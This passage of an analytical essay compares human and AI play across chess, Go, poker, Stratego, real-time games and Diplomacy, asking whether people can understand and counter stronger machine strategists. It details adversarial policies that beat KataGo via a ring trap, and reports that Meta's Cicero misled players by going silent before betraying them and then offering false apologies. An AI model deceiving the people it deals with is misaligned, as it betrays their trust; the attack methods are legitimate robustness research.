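The same problem appears in chess, where professionals use engines to prepare their openings. During the 2026 world championship match between Gukesh and Sindarov, the Hindustan Times reported that engines had rehabilitated several openings for Black that players once considered dubious or even unplayable. White had exerted real pressure from the opening in only three of the first nine games. In the fifth, Sindarov did so by reaching a fresh position that Gukesh had not been able to analyse extensively. Gukesh seemed to try something similar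 in the eighth game, but overlooked several promising options. The newspaper's columnist suspected that he had forgotten part of his preparation and had to work out his moves at the board.

A player who understood the prepared moves well could more easily work out a forgotten one. But understanding would not let them reconstruct every detail of the analysis, and sometimes a detail decides whether a move works. The small study that gave four grandmasters puzzles from AlphaZero is better evidence of understanding, because it tested them on new positions.

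### A century of better chess

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes a study by Strittmatter and colleagues (2020), who calculated how often players in 125 years of professional chess tournaments chose the move that Stockfish rated best. The share rose steadily with the players' year of birth, and rose faster for those born after about 1980. Stafford links the faster rise to engines, because these players were young enough to still be learning when very strong chess programs reached people's homes.

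Engines can't explain the earlier part of the rise, because it began long before they existed. The timing of the acceleration doesn't fit perfectly either. Someone born in 1980 was already 22 when Kramnik drew his match with Deep Fritz in 2002, so the programs available during their school years were not yet superhuman. Those programs may still have been useful training partners, but the same players also grew up with large databases of games, and later players could face strong opponents online at any hour. Comparing birth years can't separate these influences.

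The measure has two weaknesses. It counts a move almost as good as Stockfish's choice the same as a terrible blunder, as Shin and colleagues pointed out in 2020 when they proposed their own measure for Go. And a player who follows engine preparation for twenty moves gets twenty matches without having to find any of them at the board. Researchers could reduce the second problem by counting only the moves after a game leaves known openings. To isolate the effect of engines, they would also need to compare similar players who got access to engines at different times.

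Elo ratings can't measure this progress, because nobody's rating would change if everyone improved equally. Stafford gives Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue as 2795 and the highest rating any human has reached as 2882. Human play could have improved much more than that 87-point difference suggests.

### Why the gap has stayed open

Belle's tablebase was already perfect, so Browne had a fixed target, but engines that play the full game kept improving while people studied them. In 2020, for example, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that made it better at judging positions and finding subtle defences.

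The players who lost to Leela at knight odds had all had years of access to superhuman engines. Awonder Liang, born in 2003, had it for most of his childhood, and he still won none of the ten fast games he played with an extra knight. Go professionals had been studying with such programs for more than five years by 2023, when KataGo could, by an informal estimate, give the best humans a handicap of three or four stones.

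The Korean data give a rough idea of how much accuracy human players still lack. A player who starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning and loses 3.5 percentage points with every move would have no chance left after about 14 moves. A human opponent usually loses a similar amount, but a strong engine loses much less. The calculation is crude, since a few large errors make up much of the average and many of the games date from before the programs were available. But players have gained only around half a point per move, and only in the opening, so most of the loss remains.

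### Playing with an engine

A player who uses an engine during a game can improve much faster than one who only studies with it. In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly consulted an engine in an online tournament game and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim compared the first 50 moves of that game with those of her 51 other professional games. Her average loss per move was 1.02 points with the engine and 2.35 without it.

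Her median loss fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.60, so most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding big mistakes. This is one game by one player, but it fits the finding that a few moves decide most results.

Chess players have also openly consulted computers during games. In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León in a form he called *advanced chess*, in which each player could use a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in his New York Review essay that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

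In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs using three computers won, although some of their opponents were grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their computers' analysis. Engines at that time still had weaknesses that people could correct.

Correspondence chess players, who have days to think about each move, can now use engines openly. The Hindustan Times reports that the vast majority of these games end in draws, as games between engines do. Someone who would lose almost every game to Stockfish without help can therefore expect to draw against an opponent who uses it, if they have a similar engine and enough computing time.

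It is hard to tell what the human still contributes. A correspondence player can choose the opening, decide which positions to analyse overnight and compare the advice of several engines. Some players may also notice blocked positions that an engine misjudges. But a person who only copied Stockfish's moves would draw most games too. Suppose a skilled player drew 98 of 100 games against such copyists and won the other two. That score of 51 per cent would correspond to a lead of only about seven rating points, so the human contribution could be real and still barely show in the results.

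The draws need not reflect any understanding, because the copyist doesn't have to predict, recognise, explain or produce a single good move. They also depend on the fact that a careful defender can usually draw at chess. Friedel predicted in 2018 that no program would ever pass a rating of 4000, because an opponent rated 3900 would always be able to draw. Go under the usual rules has no draws, because White receives extra points that include a half, so a player whose engine is slightly weaker will lose more often than not.

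## How have humans beaten engines stronger than themselves?

A person can beat a superhuman Go engine on even terms, without computer help during the game. Kellin Pelrine, an AI researcher and expert Go player, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, which ran a version of KataGo. He also gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones and won each time, although a professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

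Pelrine learned how to do this from a program that he and his co-authors had trained to beat KataGo. The program beats KataGo nearly every time but loses to most amateurs (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

### A program trained against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on games against an unchanging copy of KataGo instead of through self-play. Such a program is called an *adversarial policy* because it learns to exploit one opponent's weaknesses and needn't play well in general.

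A weaker player normally can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, but this attacker could run KataGo's network to see how KataGo would probably reply to each move it considered. The attacker had no access to the numbers inside the network, so anyone who can run a copy of an engine could attack it in the same way.

An untrained attacker would lose nearly every game to a strong engine, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, they moved it on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more positions before each move.

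The first attacker exploited the way games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass, and KataGo sometimes passed while the scoring rules for computer Go still gave the attacker more points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo.

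The second attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take a good home computer more than an hour. Training the attacker took 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo, which would be about six years on a single graphics processor.

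Under the Elo formula, a score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker, which ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a fairly new player, after more than 2,300 games on KGS. An ordinary amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors. One rating per player can't describe results like these, so an engine with a large lead on the rating list can still have an opponent that beats it nearly every time.

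### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a group in the shape of a closed ring, then captures the whole group.

In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the attacker started a small square group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones eventually formed a ring around that part of the board. From move 74 the attacker spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, and with it a huge lead. In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chances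 stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

David Wu, who developed KataGo, suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can go round more than once, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in several positions to break the ring. This barely changed the real situation, and the best moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and changed positions very differently. This shows that the ring distorts the network's evaluation, though it doesn't prove Wu's explanation.

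Searching more positions helps KataGo resist these attacks, but not enough to stop them. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and went back to the last point in each where it could still have won. When it searched a billion positions from there, it still chose a losing move in all five. The attacker had also adapted to deeper search. Its traps took an average of 8.4 moves to close against a KataGo that searched 10 million positions, compared with 6.4 for an earlier attacker that faced much less search.

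### A trick that people could learn

Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games until he could carry out the plan himself. He set up a small group for the engine to surround, then surrounded the ring that formed. He had to make the capture certain before the engine detected the danger, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero this way, with each engine searching 100,000 positions per move.

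Other people have since used the trap against several leading engines, including Tencent's Fine Art. Some of these people may not have been especially strong players. A participant in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a 5-kyu amateur who reported a successful attempt.

People seem to have carried the idea over to other engines better than the attacking program did. Without further training, the program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against another superhuman engine, ELF OpenGo. It was still using KataGo's network to predict these opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. A person who knows that engines misjudge rings can adjust when an engine replies differently. The comparison is rough, though, because nobody has published how often people tried the trap on those engines and failed.

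### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting a few of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions containing rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat the new network when the network searched before moving, losing all 400 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new network searching 4,096 positions per move. The extra training also lowered its score against the old KataGo from 97 to 56 per cent.

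Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more thorough repair would work. They attacked later KataGo networks that had been through more of Wu's training. They also ran nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The last engine lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already met. But each repaired engine lost to an attacker trained specifically against it, as the table shows.

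| Engine | Attacker's training, as a share of the engine's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The repairs made attacks harder, since the original KataGo had lost 72 per cent of games even when it searched 10 million positions. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to block known attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computing used to train the attackers. But KataGo had to resist every possible attack, because one that worked was enough to beat it.

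A person would see the rings in these games as variations on one trick. The rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. The usual defence is to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over from the engine at the critical moment would get this right almost every time. KataGo's network learned to handle the rings it met in training, but failed when the details changed.

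The third repair used a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and a reader of the LessWrong post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* wondered whether this caused the blindness. Tseng and colleagues built an engine with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimated that it was slightly stronger than any human at 65,536 positions per move. At that setting, it still lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained against it. It became more vulnerable to rings as training made it stronger.

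Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that plays only against itself may never learn that a rare shape is dangerous, because neither side can exploit it.

Some of the new attacks did not need a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a "gift attack", in which KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then cannot take one back because of the rule against repeating an earlier board position. This attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search. Pelrine copied the attack by hand when KataGo hardly searched, but failed in several attempts when it searched 256 and 512 positions. An attack that works for a program may therefore be too precise for a person.

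The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and it isn't clear whether a newly trained attacker would beat the KataGo of 2026. The world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, doesn't seem to rely on such tricks. Before a match against KataGo in July 2026, he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

### Fortresses in chess

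Chess engines have blind spots too. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but can't make progress. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king around until the game is drawn. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the fifty-move-rule draw. A beginner can see that nothing will happen. According to the post, Leela does no better in such positions.

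A commenter says the developers test each change by having versions of Stockfish play each other, and have left this weakness in place because code that recognises fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that fixed the problem but was slightly weaker overall.

The post concludes that Stockfish can beat any human without understanding every position better than humans do, and that an AI could likewise defeat humanity while still being worse than people at some tasks. The part about chess is right, because fortresses are rare in ordinary play and misjudging them does little harm to Stockfish's results. But the rings that KataGo misjudges are also rare in ordinary play, and the attacker produced them in game after game. A rare weakness is therefore harmless only if the opponent can't deliberately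 create the positions that expose it.

Nobody seems to have found a reliable way to do this against Stockfish. A fortress also usually earns only a draw, as it did three times for Andrew Tang against an early version of Leela. It can lead to a win if the engine avoids the draw. In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in an online blitz game by locking the pawns and shuffling his pieces. Rybka had more material and evaluated its position as better, so it opened the position to avoid a draw by the fifty-move rule, and lost. Engines have improved enormously since then.

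### An old gambit against Leela

The amateur ArnieChipmunk beat Leela at knight odds without training a program to find a weakness. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* explains that the knight-odds version of Leela, unlike the versions for queen and rook odds, follows ordinary opening theory. This suits the engine in quiet openings, but playing without a knight is risky in sharp ones, and anyone patient enough can find by trial and error where the missing knight becomes decisive.

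ArnieChipmunk chose the Philidor Countergambit, which François-André Danican Philidor had analysed in the middle of the 18th century. It has a terrible reputation when White has all the pieces, but ArnieChipmunk had written an article about it in 2020 and thought White's missing knight might make Black's counter-attack work. Leela seldom opened with the pawn move that makes the gambit possible, so ArnieChipmunk had to wait for a chance to play it. When Leela did allow it, the game followed the sharpest line, in which Black gives up a rook, an idea the American champion Paul Morphy had worked out in the 1850s. The first few tries failed before one succeeded.

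Knowing the opening clearly helped ArnieChipmunk decide where to look. It also helped that ArnieChipmunk could lose several games and try again, and that the opponent would play the same line more than once.

### What practice made possible

The attack on KataGo and the gambit against Leela both depended on an opponent that stayed the same and on losses that had no consequences. As a made-up example, suppose one idea in fifty works reliably against a certain engine. A player who can try a hundred independent ideas has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$), and can then use it in every later game. The chance falls to 2 per cent for a player who gets only one game and picks an idea at random.

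This advantage can disappear when the opponent changes, as Kasparov found when he met an improved Deep Blue in 1997. After Wu had trained KataGo for a few months, the original attacker was almost useless against it.

Practice can also fail against an opponent that hasn't changed. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin studied KataGo for months before their match in July 2026, which he won 2–1 with two extra stones. In the first game, KataGo's second move was one that humans rarely play. Shin thought it might have been a slight mistake, but he told reporters that it had made a month of preparation useless, and he lost. In the second game, he followed a familiar sequence for more than 50 moves. This settled a quarter of the board and left less room for surprises, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

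Pelrine's wins are still strong evidence that understanding can matter. He understood one idea and used it against different engines, even when he gave them a nine-stone handicap. He did this without calculating as deeply as KataGo or memorising a fixed series of moves. People who believe that humans can counter whatever they understand can fairly cite this case, because a machine that is far stronger on average lost to a person who had grasped its mistake.

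But Pelrine had understood KataGo's mistake, which is different from understanding its good moves. A player who can explain every good move in a lost game may still learn nothing about where the winner is weak. Professionals and amateurs had studied KataGo's good moves since its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. Wu had noticed that engines misjudged such groups, but it took a program and a vast number of practice games to show that an opponent could cause the mistake at will.

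A person who had to win a single decisive contest against an unfamiliar opponent could not practise on a fixed copy of it beforehand or try again after losing. The opponent might also be better prepared, as Leela's knight-odds network was after training against humanlike mistakes.

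## Does the pattern hold when information is hidden or there are more players?

Chess and Go players see the whole position, take turns and face a single opponent. Games that lack one or more of these conditions can show whether the machines' lead depends on them. Hidden information could help a machine by concealing a plan that people would understand if they saw it, or help people by giving the machine less to calculate from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people long expected human intuition to stay ahead in poker.

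### Poker players who saw every hand

In Texas Hold'em, players bet on who can make the best hand from two private cards and five shared ones. In the no-limit form, a player may bet all their chips at any time. In January 2017 the program Libratus played the two-player version against four leading professionals. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had built it to prepare a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against itself. During a hand it recalculated the remaining bets in finer detail, and overnight it filled gaps in its strategy that the professionals had been probing. Over 120,000 hands it won about 15 big blinds per hundred hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

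Every evening the researchers gave the professionals a log of the cards Libratus had held that day. Brown, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, called this "golden information", because a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost, even though they could check which bets had been bluffs.

The professionals who lost to Libratus could also explain much of what beat them. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot (the money already staked) and all of it. Libratus sometimes bet many times the pot, and a professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to call. Strong players had avoided these overbets because they associated them with bad players. They began to overbet after the match, and professionals now train with poker programs.

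In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time and won about 5 big blinds per hundred hands. It prepared by self-play too, and searched a few bets ahead during each hand. Brown and Sandholm reported that it often opened a round of betting after only calling in the previous one, which players traditionally considered a mistake. But poker forbids players to make agreements at the table, so Pluribus's success is weak evidence about games in which opponents can form alliances.

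### Knowing the odds without gaining from them

A poker player who never bluffed would win little, because opponents would fold whenever that player bet. A good strategy therefore sets how often to bluff and leaves each case to chance.

Suppose that on the last round a player bets $b$ times the pot, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only a bluff. If a fraction $p$ of these bets are bluffs, the opponent's average gain from calling, in multiples of the pot, is

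$$p(1+b) - (1-p)b$$

The caller's average gain is zero when $p = b/(1+2b)$. For a bet the size of the pot, one bet in three should be a bluff. For a bet of ten times the pot, it is 10 in 21, or about 48 per cent, which is one reason overbets are so awkward to face. At these rates, the opponent gets nothing from the pot on average whether they call, fold or choose at random, so the bettor could announce the rate in advance without losing anything.

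In chess, a player who can't predict Stockfish's next move is missing something about the position. In this example, the opponent may understand the strategy completely and still be unable to predict the next bet, so failing to predict it is no longer a sign that they don't understand. An explanation can show why one bet in three should be a bluff, but there may be no reason why this particular bet was one.

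Knowing the probabilities still has some value. A player who knew the whole strategy could follow it by rolling dice, and would break even over many deals. The player could also profit from small errors in the strategy. If a program bluffed with 40 per cent of its pot-sized bets, an opponent who always called would gain, on average, a fifth of a pot per call. But the opponent would have to see the cards behind about 200 such bets to distinguish 40 per cent clearly from the correct 33, and Libratus was repairing its strategy every night.

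Game theorists call a set of strategies a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, even against an opponent who knows it. That guarantee disappears with three or more players, since two players can act together against another, even unintentionally. So the only evidence that Pluribus's strategy was good came from its results.

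### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy flag. Each player can see where the opponent's pieces are, but learns what a piece is only when it fights. A Hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego army has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, far too many for the methods that worked in poker.

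Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. DeepNash learned an approximate equilibrium by self-play and did not search during games. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* described several of its tactical decisions as humanlike.

DeepNash's 42 wins in the 50 games its developers counted are weaker evidence than they seem. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had already left Gravon. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they built a rival program, but DeepNash's later record supports them. In demonstration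 games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Their own program, Ataraxos, also learned by self-play. A separate network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many plausible sets of identities for those pieces, plays the game forward from each, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that turned out best. In July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, it played Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

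The match conditions favoured Niemeijer, and a former world champion considered them a large handicap for Ataraxos. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to his play, and they spread the twenty games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. He also earned money for each win and draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. But Niemeijer's twenty games were far fewer than the attacking program needed to find KataGo's weakness, so Ataraxos may have a flaw that he had too little time to discover.

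Players could describe Ataraxos's style in some detail. It puts strong pieces near the front and often hides its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It avoids some common bluffs and tries others that people think are far too risky. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, told Infobae (*Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia*, 2026) that people may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos doesn't overreact and so reveals less.

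These descriptions explain Ataraxos's habits better than why it wins. Players also said it seemed uncannily lucky, with the right piece always in the right place. An opponent who seems lucky over dozens of games is probably doing something nobody has identified. Since Ataraxos randomises its play, one game can't show whether a successful gamble was a good decision.

### Chess in the fog

Fog-of-war chess differs from ordinary chess mainly in what the players can see. Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. Nobody announces check, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king.

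*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro lists every position consistent with what it has seen, samples up to a few hundred of them and builds a tree of possible continuations, using Stockfish to evaluate the resulting positions. It then computes an approximate equilibrium and chooses at random among at most three moves. Running on a desktop computer, Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. In 2024 it beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com 16–4, with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. The player could study the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten.

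Zhang and Sandholm published how often Obscuro plays each first move. With White, it moves its queen's pawn two squares in 66.4 per cent of games and its c-pawn two squares in 29.6 per cent. With Black, it divides most of its games among four replies. An opponent who memorises these figures still can't tell which move Obscuro has played in a particular game. If Obscuro always made the same moves, an opponent who knew them would know where its hidden pieces were and effectively be playing ordinary chess, while Obscuro still couldn't see all of the opponent's pieces.

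One opening trap works even when both players know about it. White moves the c-pawn two squares and Black does the same with the d-pawn. White can then move the queen to a4, where it attacks the king along an open diagonal that Black can't see, or bring out a knight to threaten the d-pawn. No reply deals safely with both threats. White gains almost a pawn on average by usually moving the knight and occasionally the queen, even if Black knows the exact proportions.

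Hidden threats also make it hard to judge a move by its result. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, the ten shortest all ended with a queen capturing the king along that diagonal or the corresponding one on White's side. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of the losing moves are part of optimal play, though a spectator would call them terrible blunders. Their reason is that always guarding against the queen would give up too much elsewhere.

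In one game against the top-ranked player, Obscuro was losing and down a minor piece (a knight or bishop). It sent its queen around the edge of the board, leaving its own king undefended, and captured the Black king. Anyone who sees the whole board can follow the plan immediately. According to Zhang and Sandholm, Black could easily have defended against it or attacked the undefended White king, but couldn't see what was happening. So when information is hidden, a player can lose to a plan they could have understood and stopped if they had seen it.

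### Games that don't wait for a move

In the video game StarCraft II, both players gather resources, build armies and fight at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained against many other versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the matches used a single map and that AlphaStar's interface differed from the human players'. AlphaStar could take in everything visible on the map without moving a camera. In January 2019 one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a version that had to move the camera as a person does. He raided its base repeatedly, and AlphaStar kept bringing its army back to defend.

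Later that year, under conditions closer to those human players face, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three playable races. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players, so up to one in 500 may have been better. Commentators could follow most of AlphaStar's play, and professional players noticed that it built more workers than they thought efficient.

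More recent StarCraft programs have mostly faced easier tests. Researchers have been testing general language models, which are trained mainly on text, against the game's built-in opponents. In one comparison, the agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) won 65 per cent of its games against these opponents. This result doesn't show how a program would do against world champions, so the question AlphaStar left open in 2019 is still unanswered.

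Dota 2 adds teamwork, with two teams of five characters, called heroes, fighting to destroy each other's base while much of the map is hidden. OpenAI Five used a copy of the same network for each hero and trained mainly against itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. But the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, which removed much of the variety that professional teams prepare for.

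OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent, counting a game as a win if its opponents abandoned it. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

Those 42 wins are hard to explain by luck alone. Teams averaged just over two games each, so if humans had the same 0.6 per cent chance in every game, hardly any team should have won twice. Yet at least 13 of the wins went to teams that had already won. The winners may have been much stronger than the other teams, played many more games, or found a method that worked. It is therefore unclear from the public games whether people could have learned to beat OpenAI Five regularly, as some did with KataGo.

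Some of OpenAI Five's play was familiar. Early in training, it favoured large group fights and fell behind when its opponents avoided them. It later learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams commonly do.

A newer result covers real-time play more thoroughly, though in a much simpler game. In Generals.io, players expand an army across a grid they can only partly see and try to capture the enemy's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that was trained by self-play and then competed on the public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The game allows one action every half second, so the program couldn't win just by acting faster than a person can.

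The stronger of these two humans had 256 games to study a program that never changed, but won only about a quarter of them. Straka and colleagues tried to interpret the network and mostly failed. One part seemed to track where the enemy base might be. After the armies met but before the program had found the base, this part pointed to the correct small patch of the map on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guesses. The rest had no clear human meaning, though the human players may still have understood the program's moves.

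### Seven players who can talk

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises. In the *gunboat* version, they can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

Meta's program Diplodocus plays gunboat. It learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In a 2022 tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it ranked first and third.

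Markus Zijlstra, an expert who helped develop Meta's other Diplomacy program, told Dharna and colleagues how Diplodocus won. In one game it moved into his territory, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, as if offering an alliance. Once he had begun to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack. He had interpreted its moves as any experienced player would, and could describe afterwards how they had misled him. It isn't clear whether the program's strategy already included the attack when it made those moves.

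Diplodocus also played Germany as a naval power, although this left Germany's western border weak. French players often had a chance to attack, but most didn't, because a German fleet was no threat to them. In a two-player game, an opponent who sees a weakness benefits from exploiting it. With seven players, a plan can succeed even if another player understands it and could stop it, because stopping it may not be in that player's interest.

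Zijlstra learned from Diplodocus and matched its results for much of one tournament. He thinks experienced players, including himself, could raise their average score by copying its German opening. He still doesn't play it, because he dislikes risking a game he might have won more safely. So a player may understand a strategy and still not use it because they don't want to take the risk.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. It combines a language model with a program that plans moves and predicts those of the other players. Clubic reports that it finished in the top 10 per cent of an online league, and that Meta said it played at a human level.

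Cicero seems to have won more through tactics than persuasion. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen games between Cicero and humans. Cicero consistently outplayed them but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, which the best human players have mastered. Its messages generally matched its plans, and a filter blocked those that would have harmed its position, but it could still mislead by saying nothing. Zijlstra says it often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray, then apologised for not having seen a message in time. Players often accepted this excuse the first time.

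Nobody seems to have published a stronger result against top human players in full Diplomacy since then. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a language model against six copies of another program in games without messages. The model won 22.3 per cent of the games, whereas an equally strong player would win 14.3 per cent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) let general language models negotiate in the full game, but against each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) found that such models negotiate differently from people and that negotiation tactics correlate strongly with success. Machines have therefore not yet been shown to beat the best human players when winning depends on making and breaking agreements.

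### Smaller leads and missing tests

In two-player games with hidden information, the best humans lose by a clear margin, but they win more often than they could expect to against Stockfish. The table converts their scores into rating gaps using the Elo formula. Niemeijer also played Ataraxos at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side.

| Game | Human opponent | Games | Human's score | Rating gap |
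|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 20 | 15% | 300 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked player | 20 | 20% | 240 |
| Generals.io | Strongest player | 256 | 26% | 180 |
| Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 50 | 33% | 120 |

In ordinary chess, the gap between engines and the best humans is around 800 rating points. The smaller gaps don't necessarily mean these programs play worse. Sokota and colleagues note that strong Stratego play requires a lot of randomisation, so even a much better player regularly loses.

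This difference matters a great deal to a person who has to win only once. A player with a 20 per cent chance of winning each game of fog-of-war chess has only about one chance in a thousand of winning most of a 21-game match. The 20 per cent figure is uncertain, because 4 wins in 20 games are consistent with a true chance from 6 to 44 per cent.

Machines have kept their lead in two-player games with hidden information. The evidence comes from several games and includes opponents who had time to prepare. For real-time play, the best evidence comes from Generals.io, which is far simpler than StarCraft or the unrestricted form of Dota 2. Games with several players are harder to assess. Pluribus and Diplodocus did well when nobody could talk, but Cicero is the main test of negotiation. Cooperation with human partners has had little testing either. According to Clubic, the program that beat bridge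 champions in 2022 played without the bidding, which partners use to tell each other about their cards.

All these games still have fixed rules and a known winning condition, and programs can practice them cheaply. Ataraxos finished 163 million games of Stratego against itself, and its training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on many other strategic problems, but only where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

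## What does a board game leave out of a conflict in the open world?

Every game discussed so far, even Diplomacy, has a rulebook and a defined way to win. A conflict in the open world has neither, and it differs from chess and Go in several other ways. Most of these differences could help either people or a stronger strategist.

The Berlin blockade illustrates what a board game leaves out. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, where more than two million people depended on food and coal from outside. The United States, Britain and France, which governed those sectors, understood at once that the plan was to make them choose between offering concessions and letting the city run out of supplies. They supplied the city by air instead, and the blockade failed.

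### Moves that nobody has listed

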